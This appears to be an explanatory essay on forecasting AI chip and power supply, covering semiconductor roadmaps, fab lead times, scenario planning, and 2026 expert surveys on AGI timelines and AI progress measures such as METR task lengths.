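Moore's law lasted partly because the chip industry planned around it. A new generation of chips needed new printing machines, chemicals and design software at the same time. Suppliers had nobody to sell to if they were ready two years early, and lost their customers if they were two years late. The industry's shared roadmap gave all suppliers the same dates, and each chipmaker tried to meet those dates because it expected its rivals to.

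Coordination could not overcome physical limits, such as the heat that kept clock speeds far below the 2001 roadmap's forecast. Each doubling of transistor density also took more research than the last, so the trend could continue only because chip sales grew enough to pay for it. Anyone who correctly forecast transistor density in 1971 was therefore also assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that demand for electronics would grow for decades.

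AI hardware has some of the same coordination. Nvidia announces its chips years ahead, and memory makers sign contracts through 2028 and beyond. These plans make the next few years of chip production easier to predict. They help much less in predicting the total amount of AI computing, which also depends on utilities, lenders and county governments that don't follow the chip industry's schedule.

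### What planners can still use

The time it takes to build a fab sets a ceiling on chip supply that is hard to exceed. A memory fab not started by the end of 2026 can't produce anything until about the end of 2028, whatever customers offer to pay. Actual supply may fall below the ceiling, since companies can delay or cancel fabs already under construction. Companies can also raise the ceiling slightly by running existing lines beyond their rated output, as TSMC did with its 3-nanometer lines.

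Physics can show what is possible much further ahead. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay signals around the world through three satellites was about 19 years early. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples because they succeeded. Luu's *Futurist predictions*, a less selective review of well-known futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3 percent for accuracy. Calculations like Tsiolkovsky's also don't show when anyone will pay to build the machine.

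For quantities that can't be calculated this way, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, and even a wide range can help with a decision. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 2 to 45 GW of power would be available in 2030 for one training run spread across many sites. A developer planning a 1 GW run could still conclude that power would probably be available somewhere.

Planners can also write several scenarios and look for a decision that works in most of them. For example, SK hynix's plan to build fab shells early and add tools only as needed makes sense in both a shortage and a glut. Planners who do this don't need any one scenario to come true, which matters because Mullins found that only 30 percent of forecasts from scenarios and similar exercises were correct.

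Frequent revision helps most when a company can postpone part of its spending. In the solar example, someone who updates the forecast every two years relies only on forecasts with a typical error factor of about 1.3 or less, compared with 4.7 for a single twenty-year forecast. A company can order chips in stages as the forecast is updated, but a utility can't build a transmission line two years at a time, so it still has to make a long forecast and accept the risk.

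Forecasters have often had to revise their predictions about AI itself. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), three researchers at the AI Futures Project spent 2025 pushing back their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. In 2026, two of them moved their dates earlier. The group plans to revise its forecasts regularly, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

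### The 2026 survey of experts

Demand for AI hardware depends heavily on what AI will be able to do, so a wrong forecast of AI leads to a wrong forecast of chips and power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

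The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

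These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

The Institute did not compare these dates with earlier ones, so the survey doesn't show whether they changed. The panel's forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040 did rise. On a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans, the experts' average went from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

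AI progress almost reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had made 84 percent of the expected gain in less than three weeks.

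*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier forecast by the same panel, in which the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6 percent a year. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported. One early success can't prove that 6 percent was wrong, but together with the METR result it suggests that the panel expects AI to improve too slowly.

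The experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A company that consults only one expert will therefore tend to get too narrow a range of forecasts.

The wording of the questions also causes problems. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the Institute for reporting answers to an earlier question as probabilities of AI progress, when the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each description of that progress. The AGI question has a similar weakness because it asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after companies begin using it. A company planning its power supply needs to know when that use will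 begin.
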